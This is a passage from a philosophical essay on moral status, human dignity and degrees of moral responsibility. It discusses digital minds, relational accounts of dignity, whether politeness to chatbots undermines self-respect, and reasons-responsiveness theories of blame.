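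We might be unable to describe a capacity that would confer higher moral status than ours, even if it existed, just as a mouse cannot conceive of making promises. And if greater mental powers raised status all the way from mice to humans, it would be a remarkable coincidence if they stopped doing so at about our level. Thomas Douglas, in "Human Enhancement and Supra-Personal Moral Status" (2013), argues that Buchanan's reply fails and offers a different answer to those who oppose enhancement on these grounds. Suppose that beings of higher status existed, and that it became permissible to harm an ordinary person to save one of them. Ordinary people would have lost some of their immunity to harm, but the new beings would have a great deal of it, so the overall distribution of immunity need not be worse than before.

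This may be a good reason not to call the creation of such beings a moral disaster, but it is little comfort to Ben. In the table, his weight under the broad steps is still 1 after the visitor arrives, and Clara's duties to him do not change. But a rescuer who can save either the visitor or two people like Ben should now save the visitor, whose weight of 3 is greater than their combined weight of 2. How bad this would be for Ben depends on whether his status also includes rights that a greater total cannot override. If he has a right not to be killed for the benefit of others, the visitor may still have priority over him in a rescue, but it would be wrong to kill him for his organs to save the visitor.

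Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom show in "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" (2021) that giving equal weight to interests would not remove the problem. A digital mind could have stronger claims than a human either because it had a higher moral status or because it gained far more well-being from the same resources. A mind on fast hardware might live through a thousand years of experience in one calendar year, and its designers might make its pleasures more intense than ours. Singer's rule would then direct nearly everything to such minds, even though it gives their interests no extra weight. Humans would still be equal to one another, but their claims would nearly always lose to those of digital minds.

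Shulman and Bostrom consider a compromise in which humans keep one ten-thousandth of all resources. Someone who cares only about total well-being would still get almost everything she wants. If digital minds made the world vastly richer, humans might live very well on their tiny share. The compromise is attractive only if the economy grows that much and the digital minds honor the agreement. It also allows humans to survive because their survival takes so few resources, and people who believe in human dignity think that others owe them more than that.

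The threshold view gives the best protection against being outranked, but it invites suspicion because a line just below ourselves, with none above, is exactly what we would draw if we were judging in our own favour. Its defenders can answer with Buchanan's emphasis on accountability. If the visitor proposes to sacrifice Ben, Ben can ask why it should be him. The visitor can understand the question, and being cleverer than Ben doesn't excuse it from answering. The dog cannot ask, so the line follows a difference that matters to how two beings can deal with each other. But Ada cannot ask either, and if others owe her as much as they owe Ben, the reason must be something other than her abilities.

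## Dignity from relationships

If people owe Ada as much as they owe Ben, the reason may be her relationship to them. She is somebody's daughter and a fellow human being, whatever she scores on a test of reasoning. Barth's reading of the image of God was a relational account, but most recent accounts leave God out. They appeal to the life that humans share, a being's capacity for community, how people already treat that being, or a commitment to equality.

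Three cases raise difficulties for all of these accounts. An old man has no family or friends, and nobody would mind if he died. A community agrees that people of another race do not belong among its equals. A companion chatbot, a program designed to converse like a friend or partner, has thousands of users who love it. If standing depended only on how others feel, the old man would have none, the racists could take it away from their victims, and the chatbot would have a great deal.

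### Why people do not eat their dead

In *Eating Meat and Eating People* (1978), Cora Diamond began with the fact that people do not eat their dead, which debates about animal rights usually skip. A man struck by lightning can no longer suffer, and his flesh might be perfectly good. If the only objection to eating people were that it involves killing or hurting them, nobody should object to eating him. Many people would be distressed to think that others might eat them after they died, but Diamond replied that this distress comes from what it is to eat a dead person, so it cannot explain what is wrong with doing so. Diamond, herself a vegetarian, noted that a vegetarian who relies on Singer's argument should be happy to eat a lamb that a car has just hit.

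Diamond's own explanation is that a person is not something to eat, and that this is part of what we understand by "human being". Having a name is also part of it. In Dickens's *Hard Times*, Mr Gradgrind calls a schoolgirl "Girl number twenty". Diamond says that he fails to recognise what sort of being he is talking to, which is unlike cheating the girl of an inheritance, in which she has an interest. Parents also hold a funeral for a baby who lived two days but not for a puppy, and differences between their abilities don't explain why.

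Diamond thinks Singer gets things the wrong way round when he works out what we owe a being from its capacities. In her view, our duties to human beings do not follow from facts about what humans are, because having such duties is one of the things that give us the idea of a human being. She distinguishes *the differences* between people and animals, which scientists can study, from *the difference*, which people have made central to their lives while knowing how alike the two are. If Lilly had managed to converse with his dolphins, he would have narrowed the differences, but people would still have named their children and buried their dead. On this account, human distinctiveness requires neither an immaterial factor nor a wide gap in ability. *Eating Meat and Reading Diamond* (Gleeson, 2008) uses Diamond's paper to reject the common philosophical opinion that being human plays no important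 role in moral thinking.

In *Three cheers for Magnifica Humanitas* (June 2026), the philosopher Edward Harcourt uses Diamond's argument to answer Leo XIV's encyclical. He agrees with the Pope that human beings have a special dignity but denies that it needs a theological foundation. He points out that people matter to one another in ways that have nothing to do with intelligence, giving the example that a dead body has a powerful presence while a robot that has stopped working is rubbish. He says that "our specialness to one another comes first", and that religions and ethical theories are rival attempts to spell it out. The Dicastery could accept part of this, since it also says that people can recognise human dignity by reason alone, but it would say that the dignity itself needs explaining as well as our recognition of it.

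Harcourt adds that this specialness is "hard-wired", part of our biology as a species. That may explain why people in every society treat the dead with ceremony, but it does not show that they are right to rank humans as they do. A tendency to distrust strangers may be hard-wired too, but that would not justify it. McMahan raises a similar doubt about Diamond. Grau (2016) reports in *A Sensible Speciesism?* that McMahan admits our funerals and our refusal to eat the dead are difficult to justify by looking only at individual characteristics. McMahan then asks whether this counts against his theory or against the practices. Diamond has at least shown that anyone who sides with the theory has to regard our horror at eating the dead as squeamishness, and few of Singer's readers realise that they are committed to this view.

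Diamond's account explains the old man's case well. When someone dies and no relative comes forward, public officials in many countries still arrange a burial or cremation and try to find out who the person was, even though they never cared about that person. The relationship that gives the old man his standing is therefore his place in a way of life in which human beings have names and funerals, rather than anyone's affection for him.

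The racist community is a harder case, because its way of life teaches its members who counts. Diamond asked whether her argument would justify slavery, since people in a slave society also learn from their daily lives what a slave is. She answers that slaveholders already recognise slaves as human but withhold part of the response that normally goes with that recognition. Suppose a slaveholder hears that his neighbour has freed all his slaves on his deathbed. He may think the neighbour foolish, but he will not think him mad, as he would if the neighbour had freed his cows. Similarly, George Orwell found during the Spanish Civil War that he could not shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench holding up his trousers, because he now saw the man as a fellow creature rather than a "Fascist".

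This gives critics of slavery something to appeal to within the slaveholders' own outlook. But Diamond admits that such appeals do not compel everyone who understands them, and a slaveholder could notice the tension and carry on. She replies that Singer's abstract principle of equality moves a callous person even less. She is probably right about persuasion, but that does not settle whether the slaves would still have had a claim if their owners had felt no tension.

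In *The Moral Depth of Human Dignity*, Simon Coghlan distinguishes the dignity that people can injure or honour by how they treat someone from the dignity that never varies, and argues that we cannot understand either without the other. One of his examples is Barack Obama's 2015 eulogy for Clementa Pinckney, a pastor whom a gunman killed along with eight worshippers in a black church. Obama described black churches as places where people loved children and taught them that they mattered. A society can exclude a race while those it excludes still treat one another as precious, so the excluders never have sole control over who belongs. Coghlan says his account is "not exactly" relational, and this seems right. If racist treatment injures people because they have a worth that never varies, relationships may explain how people learn to see that worth, but it is less clear that they create it.

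The chatbot's users treat it in some of the ways Diamond describes, such as giving it a name and telling it about their day. She says that people who do this with a pet give it "some part of the character of a person", and that they aren't responding to any interest the pet has in such treatment. Diamond also describes animals as our fellows in mortality, and Harcourt says that we bring to everything we do the knowledge that we were born and are going to die. A chatbot shares none of this, so although its users' treatment of it might suggest that it has the standing of a pet, they are more like a child with a doll than a man with a dog. This conclusion is sensible, but it depends on what the chatbot is, not only on how people respond to it.

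### Loyalty to one's species

The British philosopher Bernard Williams defended a preference for human beings in *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published after he died in 2003. He denied that the universe has any point of view from which humans could be important or unimportant. People who favour humans therefore need to claim only that humans matter more *to us*, which is hardly surprising, and not that they matter more absolutely. When we hear that humans are in a burning building, we send help without first asking how intelligent or self-aware they are.

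Singer calls favouring humans because they are human "speciesism" and compares it to racism, since a racist can also say "he's one of us". Williams replied that racists who had to defend themselves seldom relied on skin colour alone. They claimed that black people were less intelligent or less moral, which was false and served their own interests. "It's a human being", by contrast, works as a reason without further claims of this kind. Williams conceded that this does not show that the preference for humans is justified, since a critic could say that the prejudice goes too deep for anyone to give reasons for it.

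Williams then asked what the critics would value instead of species membership. Suppose they say self-awareness and rationality. If these matter because we value them, then being human matters too, because we also value that. If they matter because a universe that contains them is simply better, the critics have brought back the cosmic point of view. *Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice" ("privilege")*, a set of teaching notes, gives a good reply: someone can deny that humans matter more without taking the cosmic point of view, because that denial is a human judgement too. Williams's argument therefore shows only that neither of these competing human outlooks is justified from the cosmic point of view.

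Williams also attacked the idea, used by many utilitarians, of an ideal observer who takes in everybody's suffering equally. He thought that anyone who took it all in would find it unbearable and want to destroy the planet. Christopher Grau reports that Singer and the Oxford philosopher Julian Savulescu both object that the observer would take in happiness as well. Grau doubts that happiness would be much consolation, and cites Alyosha's refusal in *The Brothers Karamazov* to build a happy world on the torture of one child. Even if Grau is right about how the observer would feel, impartiality does not require such feelings, since a judge can weigh two people's injuries fairly without suffering either.

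Williams imagined benevolent and reasonable aliens arriving on earth. They run peaceful societies better than we do, and they propose to rid us painlessly of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Some humans would collaborate, and others would resist under the slogan "Defend humanity". The resisters would be appealing to loyalty to one's species, and Williams argued that we already use this idea whenever we give someone special consideration for being human. We rarely notice it because no other creature that we know of can make the same appeal on its own behalf.

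Singer answers that when a fair-minded and well-informed judge would side with the aliens, we should reject our tribal instinct and say, "I'm on the side that does what is right." Savulescu makes the more basic objection that species membership depends on genes or the ability to interbreed, neither of which has moral significance. Few of us would be bothered to discover that half our neighbours had bodies based on silicon rather than carbon, so Savulescu concludes that species isn't what matters.

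The best reply to this is Grau's point that people recognised one another as human long before anyone had heard of chromosomes, and the everyday idea of a human being does not depend on them. Our silicon neighbours would have grown up and gone to school with us, and we would go on calling them human. The example shows only that the biologist's concept of a species has no moral weight. *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'* (Patrone 2013) also defends Williams against Savulescu, and Grau notes that Patrone too doubts that Williams had a simple biological concept in mind.

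This answers the charge that species is arbitrary, but Savulescu also points out that a racist could stop making claims about intelligence and treat race as a reason in its own right, just as Williams treats humanity. Grau responds that Williams was describing how prejudices have actually worked. That is a fair reading of Williams, but it doesn't answer a racist who offers no excuses. Another part of Williams's essay offers a better answer. A white man who thinks that the only question is how "we" should treat "them" ignores the fact that they can answer him and have views about how to treat *him*. With animals, that is the only question there could be. Racists therefore silence people who can speak, while people who prefer humans to animals do not. But this reply relies on the ability to ask for and understand reasons, which Ada lacks.

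Loyalty to the species easily separates the old man, who belongs to it, from the chatbot, which does not. It is less clear that loyalty gives anyone dignity. A father who saves his own daughter from a fire first is not claiming that she has a higher moral status than the girl beside her. He has a special reason to save her, and the other girl's father has the same sort of reason to save his own daughter. Similarly, loyalty may allow humans to favour humans, but it gives the aliens no reason to respect us. Most people who believe in human dignity think that anyone able to understand it should respect it, wherever they come from.

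### The capacity for community

Thaddeus Metz, a philosopher who works in South Africa, bases moral status on the relationships a being is capable of. In "An African Theory of Moral Status" (2012), he draws on the southern African idea that a person is a person through other persons. People in the kind of relationship he describes identify with one another, thinking of themselves as "we" and cooperating on shared projects. They also show solidarity, helping one another out of sympathy and for the other's sake.

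A being can take part in such a relationship as a subject, who identifies with others and helps them, or as an object, whom others include and help. Metz holds that a being that can be both has full moral status. One that can only be an object has partial status, and has more of it the more fully humans can include it and care for it. A dog has some status because people can share a home with it and make its life go better, while a stone has none because nothing can be good or bad for it.

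This gives Ada more than the threshold rule did. Her score was lower than the dog's, but Metz thinks humans are naturally better able to sympathise with severely disabled humans and infants than with animals of similar abilities. She would then have a higher status than the dog, though still a lower one than Ben if she can only receive care. Ben and Clara are equals because both can be subjects and objects. But some people are much better than others at cooperating and sympathising, so Metz has to explain why this makes no difference among those with full status. Arneson's question about thresholds applies to relational capacities as well as reasoning.

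Metz counts possible relationships, so the lonely old man keeps his dignity because he could still be someone's friend. The racists cannot lower their victims' status either, because the victims can cooperate even if others refuse to cooperate with them. Metz can say that the community is mistaken about what its victims can do, which is a stronger criticism than Williams could offer. Metz can also exclude the chatbot, because its users may feel sympathy for it but cannot help it for its own sake if nothing is good or bad for it. If some future program did have a life that could go well or badly, it would pass the same test, so dignity on this account does not depend on humans being unique.

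Metz's account is weak in its appeal to what human beings find it natural to do. If over many generations people became fonder of dogs and lost their sympathy for the disabled, Ada's status would fall and the dog's would rise, although neither had changed. Metz could tie status to human nature as it is now, but then he would need to explain why our present sympathies should determine status. If he answers that we sympathize with Ada because of something valuable in her, that value would seem to give her status by itself.

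### Practice before properties

The philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh, in *Growing Moral Relations* (2012), and David Gunkel, in *Robot Rights* (2018), argue that it does not work to find out what properties a being has and then decide how to treat it, as most people assume we should. Philosophers have never agreed on which property matters. Even if they settled on consciousness, nobody could observe another being's consciousness directly. And people are already living with a being, talking to it or eating it before anyone asks about its properties.

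Gunkel takes his alternative from the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, for whom coming face to face with another person places a demand on me before I know anything about who or what that person is. Coeckelbergh puts more weight on language, habits and living arrangements. A family that names a piglet and lets it sleep in the kitchen will find it hard to send it to the butcher, even though its brain is no different from those of the pigs in the shed. On this approach, the way we live with the piglet leads us to see it as having moral standing.

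The approach is a useful warning against judging people without knowing them. A father who has lived for years with a daughter who cannot speak may understand her jokes, while a doctor with a checklist would conclude that she has no sense of humour. But this example shows that relationships help people *discover* what someone is like, since the daughter had her sense of humour before her father noticed it. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel make the more radical claim that relations come first and that moral standing depends on them.

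The old man is then a serious problem for Gunkel's view, because if nobody responds to him, it is hard to see where his standing could come from. Gunkel could answer, following Levinas, that the man's face makes a demand on people even when they all look away. But then something about the man himself matters, and Gunkel would have to explain why a doll's face does not make the same demand.

The history of racism partly supports Coeckelbergh and Gunkel, because people who excluded other races usually claimed that their victims lacked some property. Giving up the search for such properties would have removed that excuse, but it would also have prevented critics from replying that the claims were false. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel can urge the community to relate to its victims differently, and people have often changed their minds after living alongside those they once despised. But Coeckelbergh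 and Gunkel still need a reason to call this change an improvement, and that reason cannot simply reflect the critics' own practices.

Their account is the most favorable to the chatbot. Neither philosopher claims that every machine with devoted users has rights, and Gunkel treats the question as open. But if moral standing can arise from how people talk to and live with something, having thousands of affectionate users is at least a good start. Yet companies design these products to attract affection, so on this account a firm could strengthen the moral claims of its own property, perhaps including a claim not to be switched off, by giving its chatbot a warmer voice. We don't think a dishonest lover becomes trustworthy by winning someone's trust in much the same way.

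### Equality as a commitment

The British political theorist Anne Phillips also gives up the search for a property that makes people equal, but for political reasons. In *Unconditional Equals* (2021), she argues that this search turns equality into something people have to qualify for. Philosophers who proclaimed that all men are equal because they can reason often went on to doubt whether women, enslaved people or colonised peoples could reason well enough. Phillips therefore treats equality as a commitment people make and a claim they press, rather than a fact they discover. People become equals by insisting that they are and by treating each other accordingly.

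The old man is safe on this view, because an unconditional commitment does not depend on whether anyone likes him. It also includes Ada without anyone having to show that she has a hidden rational nature or that people naturally sympathise with her.

It is less obvious what Phillips can say to a community that has made a different commitment. She can point out that its victims are claiming equality, and that campaigners have usually won by pressing such claims, not by proving something about human nature. But the racists are pressing a claim too. We need a reason to think the victims are right and the racists are wrong, and our own commitment to equality does not provide one.

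In *Humanity without Dignity* (2017), Andrea Sangiovanni argues that we can defend human equality without the idea of dignity. He asks when and why it is wrong to treat someone as an inferior. A tennis player who beats a weaker opponent does him no wrong, but stigmatising people, treating them as animals or tools, and treating adults as children are wrong because they are forms of what he calls social cruelty. The cruel person exploits someone's vulnerability in order to attack or destroy their ability to develop and maintain a sense of who they are. For Sangiovanni, we are equals in the sense that nobody may treat any of us like this.

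Coghlan takes an example from the philosopher Raimond Gaita that fits this account closely. In Łódź, a Nazi forced a rabbi to spit on a Torah scroll, and when the rabbi's mouth ran dry, the Nazi spat into it so that he could continue. The rabbi lost very little materially. The Nazi chose the act because it would turn the rabbi against what was most sacred to him, and this could only happen to someone with a deep sense of who he was. Sangiovanni can explain why this was a terrible wrong without measuring anyone's worth, and he can condemn the racist community in the same way, whatever it believes about itself.

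Sangiovanni's account fits the old man less well, because people forget that he exists rather than stigmatise him or use him as a tool. Long neglect can wear away a person's sense of who he is, so Sangiovanni could treat it as a related wrong. But if the old man is content with his own company, this explanation fails, even though he still has a claim to an ambulance when he falls. Ada raises a similar difficulty if she has little sense of who she is, since much that would be cruel to do to Ben could not harm her in the way Sangiovanni describes. We would have to protect her on other grounds, such as her capacity to suffer.

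On Sangiovanni's account, the chatbot's standing depends on whether it has a sense of self that cruelty could damage. If it does not, a user who insults it every night may be developing bad habits, but he is not treating anyone as an inferior. Phillips has more trouble, because she has ruled out asking whether the chatbot qualifies. She could say that equality among humans is a response to a long history of humans ranking one another, and that chatbots have no part in that history. This explains why the commitment began with humans, but it does not show that extending it to a chatbot would be a mistake.

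### Respect that a chatbot cannot return

Some philosophers think that such devotion harms the users' own dignity. *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* (van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen, 2025) builds on the work of the philosopher Stephen Darwall, who took up Strawson's idea that blame belongs to relationships between people. In Darwall's example, a man is standing on your foot. You can demand that he move without persuading him that the world would be better with fewer crushed feet, or hoping that he feels sorry for you. A demand makes sense only if he can understand it, so in making it you treat him as someone who could make demands on you too.

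From this, van der Rijt and colleagues argue roughly as follows:

1. To respect someone as an equal is to accept that they have the authority to make claims on you.
2. Accepting this is compatible with your own dignity only if they can recognise the same authority in you.
3. Current chatbots cannot recognise anyone's authority, because they lack moral attitudes and only mimic the language that expresses them.
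4. So people who treat a chatbot as an equal place themselves below it, and fail in the respect they owe themselves.

According to legend, the emperor Caligula planned to make his horse Incitatus a consul and expected the senators to heed its advice. Thanking a toaster as a joke is harmless, but having to treat a horse as a colleague is humiliating, because the senators would be deferring to something that could never defer to them. Nobody would mistake a horse's behaviour for respect, whereas a chatbot's apologies and expressions of concern look just like it.

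On this view, asking a chatbot for the weather forecast in Oslo is unobjectionable, like pressing a button on a cash machine. Van der Rijt and colleagues are more worried when someone asks which sources on the Middle East are reliable, or how to work more without neglecting her family, because a good answer requires judgement that they think chatbots lack. They object more strongly to seeking personal advice from a chatbot, since an adviser should take the other person seriously and bear some responsibility for the advice. They consider companion chatbots the worst case, because their whole purpose is to imitate friendship or love. They accept evidence that such companions can relieve loneliness, but reply that a person who puts her interests ahead of her dignity is a standard example of someone who lacks self-respect.

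Their second premise is too strong. A nurse who is about to wash a woman with advanced dementia may explain what she is going to do, ask permission and stop if the woman pulls away. The woman may no longer be able to recognise anyone's authority, yet the nurse does not lower herself by speaking to her this way, and we would think less of a nurse who didn't. If respect without reciprocity is admirable here, a lack of reciprocity cannot be what makes politeness to a chatbot degrading. Perhaps the difference is that the nurse is respecting someone, while a chatbot's user is being considerate to nobody. That may make the user's courtesy pointless or a little sad, but it is hard to see why it should put the user beneath the machine. In any case, most users who type "please" are not accepting the chatbot's authority over them.

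The argument is more convincing about customer complaints. Someone who complains that a cancelled train made her miss a funeral wants a refund, but also wants the company to acknowledge that it let her down. Van der Rijt and colleagues point out that a chatbot can issue the refund and produce the words "I'm very sorry", but cannot mean them. A bored employee may not mean them either, but he could. The customer does not fail to respect herself by complaining to a chatbot when the website gives her no other way to complain. If anyone has offended her dignity, it is the managers who arranged for a chatbot to apologise to her.

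## Whether responsibility can come in degrees

People can ask a farmer to treat his pigs well and blame him if he starves them, but they can't ask anything of the pigs, or of a fox that kills a dozen hens and eats one. Some defenders of human uniqueness conclude that a being with duties must differ in kind from every being without them.

### The argument from sole responsibility

The American lawyer Wesley J. Smith, of the Discovery Institute's Center on Human Exceptionalism, puts the argument plainly. Smith (2015), in *More Than in God's Image*, asks what in the world could require us to treat each other, animals and nature properly if being human does not. His reasoning comes to this:

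1. Humans have duties to animals and nature, and it is fair to blame them when they fail in these duties.
2. No other creature has such duties.
3. Only something about being human can explain this.
4. So humans are unique in kind, and they have rights that no other creature has.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. Singer accepts it too, since he tries to persuade people, not foxes, to stop eating animals. The second premise is also plausible for every creature we know. Smith observed in First Things' *Moral Agency Justifies Human Exceptionalism* that after a killer whale killed someone, people rightly asked how to keep humans safe and look after the animals, not how to punish the whale.

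The argument goes wrong at its third premise. Suppose a child is drowning off a beach where Maya is the only adult who can swim. She is the only person anyone could blame for not attempting a rescue, but she is not a different kind of being from the other adults. She has a duty to attempt it because she can swim. If another swimmer arrived, he would have the same duty, and Maya would still have hers.

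Similarly, humans may be the only creatures that qualify for moral responsibility now without being the only ones that could. Smith's wording supports only the weaker claim, that no others qualify now. Humanize's *World Animal Day and Human Exceptionalism* (2020) calls humans "the only known moral species", which allows for others not yet known. Some Christians explicitly accept that possibility. Catholic Moral Theology's *The "Real and Present Threat" of Non-Human Personhood?*, a reply to Smith, argues that "person" is not a biological category, that angels are persons, and that some animals or aliens may be too.

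Infants are also a problem for Smith's claim that "you simply cannot be human without also being a moral agent", which, taken literally, is false of any newborn. Smith answers elsewhere, much as Lee and George do, that the relevant attributes belong to human nature even in people who cannot use them. This may help to explain why infants have dignity, subject to McMahan's objections. It does not help with responsibility, because we judge that by what the individual can do, not by her species. Infants also have rights but no duties, so Smith needs another argument to get from human duties to human rights.

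His argument does show that most humans can do something no other known creature can. To tell whether this is a difference in kind or in degree, we need to know what responsibility requires.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually give two conditions for moral responsibility, control and knowledge. If a man has a seizure at the wheel and hits a cyclist, he caused her injury but isn't to blame for it, because he had no control over the car, unless he knew he was likely to have a seizure. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, someone flips a switch and causes an explosion she had no reason to expect. She controlled her hand but didn't know what would happen, so it is doubtful that she deserves blame.

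Adler thought that control requires a free choice that no physical process could explain. An argument by the philosopher Peter van Inwagen supports part of this. If determinism is true, everything we do follows from the laws of nature and events before we were born. Neither is up to us, so what follows from them isn't up to us either.

Harry Frankfurt tried in 1969 to show that people can be responsible even if they could not have done otherwise. Suppose Jones is deciding whether to steal a car. Without Jones knowing, Black is watching, and will interfere with Jones's brain if Jones seems about to decide against it. Jones steals the car for his own reasons, and Black does nothing. Jones could not have avoided stealing it, yet he seems just as responsible as any other thief.

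Critics ask how Black could know in advance what Jones would do. If something earlier had settled it, anyone who agrees with van Inwagen will deny that Jones is responsible. If nothing had, perhaps Jones could have chosen differently. The example is not decisive, but it gives good reason to look at what actually led someone to act. Some philosophers, such as Derk Pereboom, go further than Adler and doubt that anyone has the kind of free will that would make people deserve blame. If they are right, humans lack this kind of responsibility too, so it cannot set them apart.

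### Recognising reasons and acting on them

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza set out the most influential account of control that does not require open alternatives. They ask whether the process that led to an action, such as ordinary deliberation, was responsive to reasons. They focus on the process rather than the person because of cases like Jones's. Black would have prevented Jones from acting on a reason to leave the car alone, but the deliberation Jones actually went through could have responded to one.

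Fischer and Ravizza's account has two requirements. First, a responsible agent must recognise reasons in a pattern that other people can understand, and some of these must be moral reasons. Suppose Eric thinks $1,000 is too much for a Super Bowl ticket but sees no objection to paying $1,001 or $5,000. He recognises that a ticket's price can be a reason not to buy it, but he doesn't understand that reason. Second, the agent's deliberation must be able to lead the agent to act on reasons. This requirement is much weaker. It is met if, in at least one possible situation, the same process would have led the agent to act on a good reason to do something else.

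A dog that stays off the sofa because its owner might come in responds in a regular pattern to something like a reason. But as far as we know, it does not recognise that it ought to consider the owner. If Korsgaard is right that animals cannot ask whether their motives are good reasons, no dog meets the requirement about moral reasons. Most adults meet it, some only just and others easily, so being a responsible agent is a range property.

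Fischer and Ravizza think that moral responsibility is all or nothing, and that only blameworthiness comes in degrees. Other philosophers have extended their account so that responsibility comes in degrees too. The disagreement is partly about how to use the word "responsibility", since both sides think that people differ in how well they recognise and act on reasons, and that this affects how much blame they deserve.

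### Why one person deserves more blame than another

Coates and Swenson (2012) begin *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility* with two friends who each promise to meet you at the airport and don't turn up. Marcia had been suffering from depression and could not get herself off the couch. Thomas was watching one of his favourite films and didn't feel like coming. Both knew they ought to come, and both would have left home if the building had caught fire or someone had offered them a million dollars. Both therefore meet Fischer and Ravizza's requirements for responsibility, but Thomas seems much more to blame.

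Coates and Swenson explain this by asking how different things would have had to be for each of them to act on a good reason. Thomas might have come if the film had been a little duller. Marcia would have needed something like the fire or the million dollars. In their terms, the nearest possible world in which her deliberation responds to a good reason is farther from the actual world than Thomas's is. They hold that the farther away this world is, the less responsible the agent is.

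Coates and Swenson use a different measure to compare a girl of fourteen and a man of thirty-seven who each rob a convenience store. Both would have walked away if they had noticed a security camera, so they are about equally able to *act* on a reason. But the girl probably *recognises* fewer of the moral reasons against robbery, and understands them less well, because she has little experience of life. Coates and Swenson conclude that she is less responsible. They add that teenagers have more trouble controlling their impulses.

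This seems to let bigots off lightly, since many do not recognise that they have reasons to treat everyone as equals. Coates and Swenson reply that a man who dulled his conscience by choosing to think hateful thoughts for years is responsible for dulling it. They accept that a racist who grew up in the American South before the Civil War is somewhat less responsible for his attitudes than a racist today, though still blameworthy.

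A more selfish Thomas, who would not give up a film for a friend unless somebody paid him a million dollars, is a harder case for Coates and Swenson. The possible world in which he comes to the airport is as distant as the one in which Marcia does, so on this measure his selfishness reduces his responsibility. They could say that he made himself selfish, but perhaps he has always been selfish.

Nelkin (2016), in *Difficulty and Degrees of Moral Praiseworthiness and Blameworthiness*, holds that how much praise or blame people deserve depends partly on how difficult it was to do the right thing and how much they would have had to sacrifice. She argues that even a very fine measure of responsiveness to reasons, such as Coates and Swenson's, does not capture difficulty. This fits the case of the selfish Thomas, who would have sacrificed only the end of a film by getting up, however unlikely he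 was to do it.

Hartford (2022), in *Difficulty & quality of will*, adds that difficulty reduces blame only when it weakens the evidence that someone cared too little. A woman who misses her friend's piano recital because of a snowstorm may still care about the friend. If she misses it on a mild evening because she finds supporting her friends exhausting, her difficulty comes from not caring and is no excuse. How much people have to care about someone also depends on their relationship. In the film *Force Majeure*, a father runs from an avalanche and leaves his wife and children at the table. The waiter faces the same danger, but the wife would have no right to resent him if he ran.

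On this view, how much blame people deserve depends on both their abilities and what they owed to the people they let down.

### The same fire, lit by four people

Suppose someone lights a pile of newspapers behind a shop, and the fire spreads and destroys the building. Four different people might have done it.

A girl of six finds a lighter and wants to watch the paper burn. She knows her father has told her not to play with fire, but she doesn't know that flames can climb a wall or that a shopkeeper can lose her livelihood. Her father may be cross with her for disobeying him, but she has hardly any responsibility for the loss of the shop.

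A boy of fifteen sets fire to a shop because his friends dare him. He knows that fires spread, and he would stop at once if the shopkeeper came out. But he gives little thought to how the fire would affect her, and he finds it harder than an adult would to walk away while his friends are watching. He deserves blame, though less than an adult would.

Suppose a sober woman of forty wrongs a shopkeeper for refusing her credit. She understands what she is doing and could easily go home instead, so she is fully responsible. If she had been drunk, she would have had less control at the time, but she would usually still be responsible for getting drunk.

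An eighty-year-old man with dementia starts a fire, believing he is lighting the stove in his childhood kitchen. His reason is sensible, but he doesn't know what he is doing, so he isn't responsible for the fire. In the early stages of dementia, though, he might know exactly where he was. With some forms of the disease, he might be able to say that lighting the fire was wrong and still be unable to stop himself. We therefore can't judge how responsible he is from the diagnosis alone.

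As the girl grows up, there will be no particular day on which she becomes responsible. This is awkward for anyone who thinks responsibility comes from a power that people either have or lack. Kant, for example, placed free choice outside the ordinary course of causes in time, which makes it hard to see how growing up or falling ill could make someone more or less free. A defender of the immaterial factor can reply that the girl has had the power since birth and is slowly becoming able to use it. That is consistent with everything we observe, but we decide how much to blame her by assessing how well she can use the supposed power, so the power itself makes no difference to our verdict.

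### How the law divides the scale

Courts need definite answers, so lawmakers draw lines. In England and Wales, a child under ten cannot commit a crime. A girl who lights the fire the day before her tenth birthday cannot face prosecution, but she could if she lit it two days later. The age is twelve in Scotland and fourteen in Germany. The lines are partly a matter of policy, since children in these countries do not mature at such different ages. They also serve other purposes, such as sparing young children a criminal trial.

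Some rules depend more on the individual's own capacities. A German court may convict someone aged fourteen to seventeen only if he was mature enough to see that his act was wrong and to act on that understanding. These two conditions are very nearly Fischer and Ravizza's requirements. In England, the man who thought he was lighting a stove could be found not guilty by reason of insanity, because a disease of the mind prevented him from knowing what he was doing.

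A real English case closely resembles the imaginary fire. In 2000, two boys aged eleven and twelve lit some newspapers behind a shop in Newport Pagnell and left, expecting them to burn out. The fire spread and caused about £1 million of damage. A jury convicted the boys after the judge told it to consider whether the risk would have been obvious to an ordinary adult. In 2003 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, overturned the convictions. It held that people are reckless only if they are aware of the risk they are taking.

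English law also recognises diminished responsibility as a partial excuse for murder. It applies when a recognised medical condition substantially impairs a killer's ability to understand what he is doing, form a rational judgement or control himself, and helps to explain the killing. The jury then convicts him of manslaughter instead of murder. Murder carries a mandatory life sentence, but for manslaughter the judge can choose a sentence that reflects how badly the condition affected him. The excuse thus adds a step between full guilt and acquittal, and sentencing can reflect some differences in degree within that step.

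### Responsibility between people

These legal tests focus on the state of mind of the person who did the harm. In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), the British philosopher P. F. Strawson started from how people react to one another. If a cyclist knocks you over because her brakes failed, your wrist may hurt as much as if she had aimed at you, but you will not resent her in the same way. Strawson thought that resentment and gratitude respond to the goodwill, ill will or indifference others show us, and that holding people responsible consists largely in such reactions. To resent someone is also to demand that she treat us with proper regard.

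We give up resentment for different reasons. The cyclist has an excuse, because her brakes failed and she meant no harm, but we can still demand that she take care. In other cases, we stop demanding this. The Open University's course material on Strawson distinguishes people who are temporarily not fully responsible from those who are not fully responsible because of who or how they are, such as children and addicts. We may take what Strawson called the objective attitude towards them, and think about how to manage, treat or train them.

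These attitudes can mix. A man whose wife has dementia may feel hurt by a sharp remark in the morning, when she is herself, and treat the same remark as a symptom in the evening. Parents move gradually from managing a child to making demands of her, and they often demand slightly more than she can yet do, because this is how she learns. Strawson's account therefore allows for degrees of responsibility, and it explains why we sometimes hold people responsible a little before they fully are.

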